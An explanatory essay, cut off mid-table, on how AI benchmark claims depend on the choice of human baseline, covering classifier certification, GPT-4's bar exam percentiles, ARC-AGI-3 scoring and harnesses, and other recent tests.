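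Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proposed a way to show that a model beats its labellers when nobody has the true answers. Their method works for tasks in which people choose a label from a fixed list, and it needs several people to label the same items.

1. Measure how often pairs of annotators agree. If each is right with probability *a*, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least *a*² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so *a*² cannot exceed the agreement rate. Agreement of 81% means that their accuracy is at most 90%.
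2. Measure how often the model agrees with the annotators' combined label, such as the majority vote. On a further assumption, the model's true accuracy is at least this high. If it agrees 92% of the time, its accuracy is at least 92%.
3. Compare the two limits. Here the model is at least two points more accurate than the average annotator.
4. Allow for chance. With *N* items, the probability that a measured rate misses the true one by *t* or more in the unfavourable direction is at most exp(−2*Nt*²). Subtracting this probability for each of the two limits from 1 gives the confidence in the result.

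For a group of *K* annotators with different accuracies, the upper limit on their average accuracy is

√( (1/*K*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ P(*i* and *j* agree) )

The sum counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the limit too high for small groups. Xu and colleagues also use a version that leaves out self-agreement. It gives a tighter limit, but it is approximate and not guaranteed to hold.

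Step 2 also assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than the same wrong one. Measured agreement counts the model as correct when it shares the annotators' mistake, and as wrong when it is right and they are not. If the assumption holds, the model's score loses at least as much from the second error as it gains from the first.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 test items and five annotators per item. The upper limit for the average annotator was 90.4%, or 87.9% in the tighter version. A model called SemBERT agreed with the combined labels 91.9% of the time, and the confidence that it beat the average annotator was above 99.9%. On a test of whether a text is positive or negative, the best model also exceeded both limits, but with only 62% confidence. On a version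 with five categories, no model came close to either limit. That doesn't show that the models were worse than people, because the method can only show when a model is better.

They checked the assumptions on two sets of 100 computer-generated images whose right answers they knew. Ten crowdworkers named the most common colour in each image of one set, and ten named the most common shape in each image of the other. Both assumptions held. But the models in that experiment learned to detect shapes in generated images, and presumably had no human labels to imitate. On SNLI the models trained on labels from people much like those who wrote the answer key, so Declerck and colleagues' objection applies. If the annotators share a bad habit and the model has learned it, the model will tend to make the same mistakes on the same items. The assumption then fails, and agreement overstates the model's accuracy.

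Whether a model can become more accurate than the people it learns from depends largely on what kind of mistakes they make. A model cannot learn random slips, so it may well end up more accurate than the people who made them. Xu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's 1970 finding that a simple model trained to mimic experts' judgements could predict outcomes better than the experts did. But a model can learn shared misconceptions as easily as the truth. Xu and colleagues recommend checking a small set of items with reliable answers, which would show whether slips or misconceptions dominate. Even a sound certificate shows only that a model outperforms the average annotator, which is a much weaker sense of "superhuman" than the one in chess.

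### Building a sound baseline

Other AI tests also have poor human baselines. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, using a framework drawn from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly. They published the framework as a checklist for researchers running such studies.

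A sound human baseline tests people from the group named in the claim. The people and the AI answer the same items under similar conditions, and there are enough items to detect the claimed difference. At 90% accuracy, 100 items give a standard error of 3 percentage points, and reducing it to half a point takes 3,600. More items do not make up for too few people, because if five annotators are unusual, having them answer more questions does not make them more representative.

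Having people label an entire test need not be expensive. If a BoolQ question takes a minute, five workers could each have labelled the whole test in about 270 hours of combined work, for around $6,400 at SuperGLUE's rate of pay.

Declerck and colleagues also recommend training and paying people properly, keeping documents used in training out of the test, and asking annotators to explain their answers, which should make them more careful and expose ambiguous items. Perhaps their most useful suggestion is to publish every person's answers, so that readers can work out the mean, the median, the best score or the majority vote themselves instead of relying on whichever one the researchers chose. Some newer tests, including the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, have better-documented baselines.

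Companies' reports on their own models raise the same problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard, notes that these reports may describe a model as above the human average without defining the humans' level of expertise, or give no human comparison where one would be highly relevant. The standard says a developer should describe who the people were, how it recruited them and how it elicited their performance, for instance through the time, resources and incentives they had. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet it with a weak baseline as long as it described the weakness.

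## The bar exam: a percentile depends on who else sat the test

A professional exam has a better comparison group than most language-understanding tests, because thousands of people take it who have studied for years and badly want to pass. In March 2023 the AI company OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated US bar exam, the qualifying test for lawyers, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

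Even the main critic of this claim accepts that GPT-4 very probably passed. The argument is about the percentile.

### How GPT-4 sat the exam

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) simulated the Uniform Bar Exam in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. The exam, which many US states use, takes 12 hours over two days. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest come from six essays and two practical tasks in which candidates draft a document, such as a memo, from a file of materials. The pass mark varies by state from 260 to 273 and is most often 270.

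GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of about 68% for students. For the written half, the researchers used the questions from July 2022 and gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the answers and gave them an average of 4.2 out of 6, where 4 is generally a pass. Together, the two halves gave GPT-4 a total score of 297, one point below OpenAI's figure.

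### One score, several percentiles

The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for the total score. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) points out that OpenAI's report cites sources for its percentiles on other exams but none for this one. The most likely source of the bar exam percentile is a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on a chart from "a recent exam administration". The best-known charts online come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, similar exam. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 70th on the July 2018 chart, where GPT-4's 298 is at about the 68th.

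The two charts differ because many people who fail in July try again in February, so a February chart compares GPT-4 largely with people who have already failed. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeaters and only 284 were first-timers. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters there passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. California, which has its own exam, also had a lower pass rate in February. In February 2026, 1,211 of its 3,931 candidates passed, or 31%, according to EIN Presswire's *How Law Schools Fared on California's February 2026 Bar Exam* (2026). The rate in July was 48%, according to Sky News Arabia's *رسوب نحو نصف المتقدمين لامتحان مزاولة المحاماة بكاليفورنيا* (2026).

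About 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would rank among first-timers, and among those who passed. No chart exists for either group, so these estimates assume that scores follow a normal distribution. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, which makes the average total 287.6. The standard deviation σ comes from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

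σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*

Here *x* is the pass mark, μ is the average, and *z* is how many standard deviations the pass mark lies from the average, based on the share of candidates who failed. Martínez's published percentiles imply a standard deviation (σ) of about 35. That puts GPT-4's 298 at 0.3 standard deviations above the average, or the 62nd percentile. To compare GPT-4 with those who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, about 31% of first-timers. Of every 100 first-timers, about 69 remain, and GPT-4 outscored 62 − 31 = 31 of them, or 45%.

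| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for those who passed, but that is the value for a score of 300.)

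GPT-4's answers scored higher than those of most first-time candidates but lower than those of most candidates who passed. On the written half, GPT-4 scored higher than most people only in the February group. OpenAI called the percentiles in its chart of exam results conservative because it plotted the lower end of any range, but its bar exam figure is the highest of the four. The claim that GPT-4 scored in "the top 10% of test takers" was roughly true for one group, but probably not the group most readers had in mind.

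The right comparison group depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring first-time candidates, or those who pass if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. First-timers seem the fairest choice for a claim about people who take the exam, since anyone who sits it three times otherwise counts three times. Those who passed are a more demanding comparison, as an average first-timer would be at about the 28th percentile among them.

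The 15th percentile for GPT-4's written work is probably a little low. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, but some of those people passed because of their multiple-choice scores, and GPT-4 outscored them on the essays. If scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, for instance, GPT-4 would be at about the 20th percentile.

The comparison group also changes from year to year. Sky News Arabia reports that pass rates fell by at least three percentage points in 2026 in all six jurisdictions with the most candidates, and some law professors partly blame students' excessive reliance on AI. If they are right, a model could score in a higher percentile without improving.

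### Doubts about the score itself

All these percentiles assume that the score of 298 is correct. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got almost exactly the same result, 75.6%. But GPT-4 got 70.9% right when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions with explained answers. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Including sample questions was reasonable, since human candidates practise on them too.

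The essay marks are less certain. Official graders are trained, use a detailed rubric, and first mark 30 essays blind to agree on a standard. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers whose marks are unpublished, and they knew they were grading a machine. But they say they marked conservatively, and outside reviewers gave a selection of the answers the same marks or higher. Still, GPT-4 did poorly on other writing tests, scoring no better than GPT-3.5. It reached about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and between the 8th and 22nd on a school-level English literature exam.

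Martínez calculates that if the true score for the written half were nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop on that half from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-timers, and to below the 5th among those who passed. It would still pass the exam comfortably. The claim that it passed is much more reliable than the percentile, because so many candidates score near the middle that a small change in score can move the percentile a lot. On the July chart, going from 290 to 300 raises a candidate by 11 percentile points.

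### From passing the exam to practising law

Suppose everyone agreed on the percentile. It would still be unclear how good a lawyer GPT-4 would make.

An exam tests a small, non-random sample of what a job requires. Examiners look for questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones, so they have no reason to test what practically every candidate can do, such as remembering what a client said a few days earlier. They also leave out skills that are hard to test in an exam. People who have learned enough law to pass usually have these other abilities too, but a model, like Deep Blue at chess, may succeed by a different method and lack them.

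AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a newsletter article from the time of GPT-4's launch, argues that a model that has seen a vast number of similar questions can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. It also criticises bar exams for overemphasising subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. Martínez adds that the exam is closed-book for people but in effect open-book for a model that has absorbed a huge body of text. Human candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, because a higher score earns them nothing. A high percentile therefore means less on the bar exam than on the LSAT, the law school admission test, where every point can help.

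Exam scores may still be useful for evaluating models. Researchers can test whether the scores predict anything else by comparing models with one another, much as they would with people. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* reports a correlation of 0.89, across ten models, between scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and users' preferences between the models' answers. The sample is small and users' preferences don't measure legal skill, but the result suggests that exams can rank models sensibly. It doesn't show that a model that scores as well as an average lawyer can do that lawyer's job.

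Indian exams provide a more direct test. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top human score on all four objective exams, by about 20 points on the one for the Delhi judicial service. This comes close to supporting a claim that the model outperforms every human on those exams. But on three written papers for advocates, all five graders gave the model a lower total than the human, by between 9 and 50 marks. A person who came first in the objective exams would presumably do well in the written ones too.

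*LexRubric* (2026), which tests models on open-ended legal tasks, found a similar pattern in China. Most strong models score higher on judicial exam questions than on legal consultation, where they have to work out what the client wants, organise the facts and give practical advice.

### Exam questions in the training data

A model may do well on an exam because it has already seen the questions. To check for this, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and searched the training data for them. It found none of the bar exam questions, but 39% of the LSAT questions.

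AI Snake Oil calls the method superficial because it would miss a question with changed names and numbers. The article also cites a result from programming contests, in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

The objection is weaker for the bar exam, at least for the written half, whose questions date from July 2022, ten months after the training cutoff that AI Snake Oil gives for GPT-4. The multiple-choice questions came from earlier exams, in a practice paper that anyone can buy, and GPT-4 did much better on them. Memorisation might explain part of that difference, but choosing an answer may also just be easier for models than writing one. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) objects that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's finding of no contamination. But a match in the training data does not prove that the model benefited from it. GPT-4 did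 worse on the LSAT questions flagged as matches, getting 64% right, than on the rest, where it got 84%.

### Bar exams in 2025 and 2026

Newer models do far better on multiple-choice questions. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), a press release from a legal AI company, reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 questions on an official 200-question US practice exam, scoring 88.5% to 93.5%. In Martínez's tests, 79.5% was enough for the 95th percentile among July candidates. On the All India Bar Examination, GPT-5.5 got 97% and Claude Opus 4.8 got 91%, according to India PR Distribution's *LeXi AI, an Indian legal AI, topped AIBE*, another press release. Both releases advertise a product that outscored these models, so their publishers had little reason to inflate the models' scores. However, the questions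 were public and may have been in the training data.

Results on written exams are closer to those of human candidates. In Taiwan, where candidates must finish in the top third to pass, five models reached the threshold and the best approached the average of those admitted, according to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), which used AI models as graders. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gave Thai bar essays to eight models and 42 students. It counts two models (25%) and 15 students (36%) as passing, but it also lists a score of 16 for GPT-5.4 Pro, above the pass mark of 15. Including that model raises the models' pass rate to 37.5%, slightly above the students'. Either way, the models' pass rate matters little, because anyone who needs legal help can choose the best model. The top two scored 20 out of 30, close to the second-best student.

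A system can reach the pass mark and still score below the average candidate. On the multiple-choice part of Japan's 2026 bar exam, the pass mark was 99 out of 175 and the average candidate scored 118.1. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, scored 88 unaided and 104 when it could look up legal materials. The higher score is a pass, but it is about 14 points below the average. Scores can also differ by 10 to 16 points when the same system repeats the same exam, so a system that passes once could fail on another run.

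People still make percentile claims, and some definitions of AGI rely on them, but recent legal comparisons more often report accuracy, pass marks or win rates. A win rate is easy to mistake for a percentile. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026). That win rate could mean that the AI beat every professor three times out of four, or that it beat twelve of them every time and the other four never.

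OpenAI now promotes its legal AI with a score instead of a percentile. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reported that its system had earned full credit on 20.8% of 120 legal assignments, the best result of any system tested. To turn that score into a percentile, someone would have to choose a group of lawyers and give them the same assignments.

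## ARC-AGI: one set of puzzles, several human baselines

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, pays members of the public to try the same puzzles as AI models. Its human data are better than those behind most AI tests, and it publishes much of them. Even so, human results quoted for the latest version range from 42% to 100%, so an AI system that scores 60% is above some and below others.

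### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, which the foundation describes in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, for example, the player has to discover what the guards do and what counts as winning.

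Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that the games require little more than basic ideas about objects, space and physics. They wanted to measure how efficiently a player learns something new, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

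Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the "semi-private" set, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones for both people and AI.

The foundation tested human performance by inviting members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, without mentioning ARC or AI. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 458 participants, while the technical report lists 486. Participants came from a range of occupations and were not selected for skill at puzzles. Each 90-minute session paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. They got through about nine games per session, and about ten people tried each game.

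### Where "humans score 100%" comes from

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It kept a game only if at least two people, working independently, finished every level on their first attempt. Otherwise, the developers revised or dropped it. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games, so the 100% is a result of how it chose the final 135.

The figure is a kind of pooled human score. It shows that people can finish every game, but no participant scored 100% on the whole set or could have done so in a session of nine games. The rule also lets in some games that most people can't finish. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten randomly chosen testers will.

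For each of the 25 public games, ARC Prize published the number of people who played and the number who finished. In total, players finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest (code name bp35). In six games, more than half of the players finished; in four, exactly half did; and in the other 15, fewer than half did. One game accounts for 54 of the plays because it was part of an early preview. Without that game, players finished 45% of plays.

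This probably understates what the participants could have done. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the 20 allowed, so many people seem to have given up early. The $5 bonus gave them some reason to, since a person stuck on a hard game could earn more by moving on to an easier one. ARC Prize excluded a few participants who did this to excess. Finishing is also a strict criterion. In bp35, four of the people who failed had completed eight of the nine levels. The private games are harder, though, so presumably a smaller share of people finish them.

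### The efficiency baseline

ARC Prize scores an AI system by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline, rather than by how many games it finishes. Until April 2026, the baseline was the number of actions the second-best player took. ARC Prize then found that luck mattered too much. In at least one level, an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky run could set a baseline that good reasoning couldn't match. The baseline is now the upper median number of actions among people who completed the level, which is the third-lowest number if four or five people completed it.

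This median excludes people who failed the level, so it is harder to beat than it sounds. Suppose ten people play a game and four complete the last level. An AI that uses fewer actions than the third-placed person has beaten eight of the ten, because it also did better than the fourth and the six who did not finish, even though its score is only slightly better than the median. On an early level that everyone completes, the same score would mean beating only five people.

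The technical report also describes a "best first-run playthrough", which adds up the fewest actions anyone needed on each level, even if different players achieved them. This is a pooled human score in the strict sense. A fourth reference point, the "optimal playthrough", is an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already understood the game. The difference between these two shows how many actions even the best newcomers spend exploring.

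| Human figure | Whose performance it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Games that humans can solve | At least two of about ten people per game | 100% |
| Plays that ended in a finished game | Everyone who played the 25 public games | 42% |
| Average score under the AI scoring rules | Human testers, as OpenAI estimated it | 48% |
| Baseline until April 2026 | Second-best player on each level | Set to 100% |
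| Baseline since April 2026 | Upper median of those who completed each level | Set to 100% |

The 48% comes from a single sentence in OpenAI's July 2026 post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. OpenAI says it estimated the figure from the official records of people's games, but does not show the calculation. The company had an interest in a low human figure, since its own model had scored 38.3%. Still, 48% is plausible. People who don't finish a game get credit for the levels they completed, which would raise the average above 42%, and people who finish slowly lose credit, which would lower it again.

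### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

(h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

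A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero, and no level can score more than 115%. (The equation in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so the last level is worth 6/21, or about 29%, and the first is worth about 5%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average over all games.

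Squaring is meant to penalise systems that try everything until something works, but it can produce odd rankings. A player who finishes all six levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. Another who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%, although most people would say the first player did better.

An AI can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that is what the score means. Because good levels can earn up to 115%, an AI that does very well on the first five levels can take about 26% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still score 100% for the game. ARC Prize raised the cap from 100% so that one poor level would not keep an otherwise excellent game from scoring 100%.

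### What scores under 1% meant

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in its headline that every frontier model scored below 1%, and described the games as ones that "humans solve with ease". Readers could easily conclude that people finish every game and AI finishes fewer than one in a hundred.

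The article warned that the two figures are on different scales. The human 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished. The AI figure is a squared measure of efficiency that gives little weight to early levels, and at the time it used the second-best player as its baseline. On that scale ordinary people would have scored far below 100% too. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average person uses the later, easier baseline and appears to cover the public games, so the average person's score on the private games in March would probably have been lower.

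The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast "basically p-hacking" (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result). The post is right that the selection of games guarantees the high human figure and that the formula lowers the AI figure, but the charge is too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules and has a reasonable argument for measuring efficiency. In July, Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* claimed that humans "reliably score >90%", which the published results contradict.

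The models were still bad at these games. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. A model with a total of 0.5% can therefore have completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight. For instance, it could have finished only the first level of every game, using about three times as many actions as the baseline. So in March 2026 the average person was well ahead of every model tested, though not by 100 to 1.

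ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 7.8% by July, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%.

### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that runs a model during a test and controls what information the model receives, what it retains and what tools it can use. OpenAI thought that ARC Prize's harness was limiting its models' performance. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit within that limit. A single level can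 take 50 actions, so the harness could delete the start of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize chose a minimal harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms and to avoid crediting a model with the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. In an early test, researchers developed harnesses using three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35, the game that 12 of 14 people failed to beat. ARC Prize concluded that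 success with a special harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games. But tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness seems to have carried over to some new games and not to others.

OpenAI's settings, by contrast, are not specific to these games. They also bring the test closer to what the human participants did, because people in the testing centre remembered their thinking from one move to the next.

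### Astra's two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both kinds of harness. With the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. Each run cost about $17,000 to $23,000 with the adapter and $26,000 to $50,000 with the standard harness.

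| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting, 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasizes this result and points out a flaw in the most widely shared comparison. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI states that Astra ran with the company's harness, but Sol's 7.8% came from the standard one. With the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score from a couple of months earlier.

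The headline of Constantin's article goes too far in the other direction. The harness let Astra perform to its ability, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, had much the same settings in July and did far worse, scoring 38.3% even on the easier public games.

Even the lower of Astra's two scores is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, and Astra earned it on harder games. The choice of harness therefore determines whether Astra's score is nearly perfect, but probably not whether it beats the average person tested at the testing centre.

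ARC Prize also compared action counts directly. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence for a most-humans claim, because the baseline is the median of those who completed the level. On nearly every level, Astra learned the game with less trial and error than most of the people who tried it. The result is not enough for an any-human claim, because the 96% refers to the median rather than the best first-run playthrough, and even the best of about ten people would be a weak stand-in for the best person alive.

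The result also depends on counting actions rather than cost. Astra's most successful run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus the bonus. If they finished 42% of those games, as they did with the public ones, that comes to about $35 per finished game, around a tenth of Astra's cost per game, at least at September's prices.

Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected machines to remain less efficient than people even once they could finish the games. It now says that models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found the same pattern with an agent called SARBLOH. In one run, SARBLOH completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games and matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those, or about 52% of all 183.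 Leaving out unfinished levels changes the efficiency figure a lot for SARBLOH but little for Astra.

The subtitle of that paper attributes the failures to perception, not planning. ARC Prize had argued that perception was not the obstacle, because models could succeed in the same format with the right strategy. If perception does matter, the comparison with people is less equal than it looks, since people saw a coloured picture and the models received the grid as text. That disadvantage would make Astra's result more impressive and the March scores less informative about reasoning.

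OpenAI included Astra's 99.9% score in its announcement that the era of AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Most of what people have to learn in life lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of the foundation's games.

### The same problem in ARC-AGI-2

The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 and uses static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the player has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize also listed human performance on this version as 100%, because each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

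The average person did much worse, and ARC Prize has put average human performance at 60%. On the 120 puzzles it uses to test commercial models, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, or roughly half. The technical report also gives an average of 75%, but that seems to include a large set of easier practice puzzles.

The leaderboard's human score for ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 version, was 98%, achieved by a single person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. In a separate study, crowdworkers averaged 64% on a public set of puzzles from the same version. The second version was a good deal harder for people, though the leaderboard's human scores made it look slightly easier.

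The date at which AI overtook humans depends on which human baseline is used. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, it roughly matched the average participant, but on the leaderboard it seemed to be only halfway to human level. Astra has since scored 95.0%, which is far above the average participant but below 100%, a score no individual is known to have achieved.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

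ARC-AGI tests whether a system can work out something unfamiliar. A system that does this better than most people might still get simple things wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google published in November, is meant to measure how often that happens. It has 544 questions that most people should find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

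The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family is based on a seed question that had to be simple and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to be embarrassing. At least one of five models also had to get the seed question wrong at least once in four tries.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

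Arithmetic explains part of this drop. A model that is right 96% to 98% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right 85% to 92% of the time. The lower figure therefore needn't reflect any weakness beyond the 2% to 4% of wrong answers.

Visual perception questions account for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on these than on questions with text and symbols, since it is of limited use when a model has misread the picture.

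The researchers deliberately looked for questions that models get wrong, so the error rate on these questions is no guide to the error rate on easy questions in general. SuperGLUE's selection of tasks exaggerated the human lead in a similar way. The results are therefore almost no evidence about whether AI beats most people at most tasks. But a biased search is a fair test of the claim that AI beats every person at every task, because a single counterexample refutes that claim, however it was found.

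Whether the exam provides such a task depends on how well people score on it. A person who counts coffee mugs for an hour will also make mistakes, and people sometimes get a question wrong even when most of them can answer it. Showing that people are more reliable would require the same people to answer all four variants, more than once, under the same scoring rule.

The five best models all scored 100% when one success within a family was enough. That measure takes the best of several tries, as a pooled human score takes the best of several people. By that standard, these models can do everything in the exam, but they can't yet be relied on to do it every time. For a job such as reading the labels on medicine bottles, models should be compared with people on how reliably they succeed.

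## FrontierMath and open problems: mathematicians singly, in teams and combined

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that experts wrote to test AI. The easiest are at upper-undergraduate level, and the hardest would challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, held a competition to see how well people do on it. The competitors worked in teams, so Epoch could take the human score to be the average team's score, the best team's score, or the number of problems that at least one team solved. An AI model scored higher than the average team but lower than both the best team and the teams' combined total.

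### The 2025 competition

About forty people competed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in eight teams of four or five. Entrants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for instance with a PhD or a very strong record in student competitions. Most teams had about as many undergraduates as subject experts. Each team had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems, and the top three won cash prizes. Teams could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

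Epoch chose problems that would compare reasoning rather than knowledge, because AI models can draw on more mathematics than any one person knows. Seven were general problems that able undergraduates could attempt, and sixteen were advanced problems in fields that the participants knew. This selection helped the humans, and Epoch thought AI was very likely already ahead of people on the full benchmark if knowledge counted too.

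The AI system was OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, which at the time was the best on FrontierMath.

| Who | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4 to 5 | 19% |
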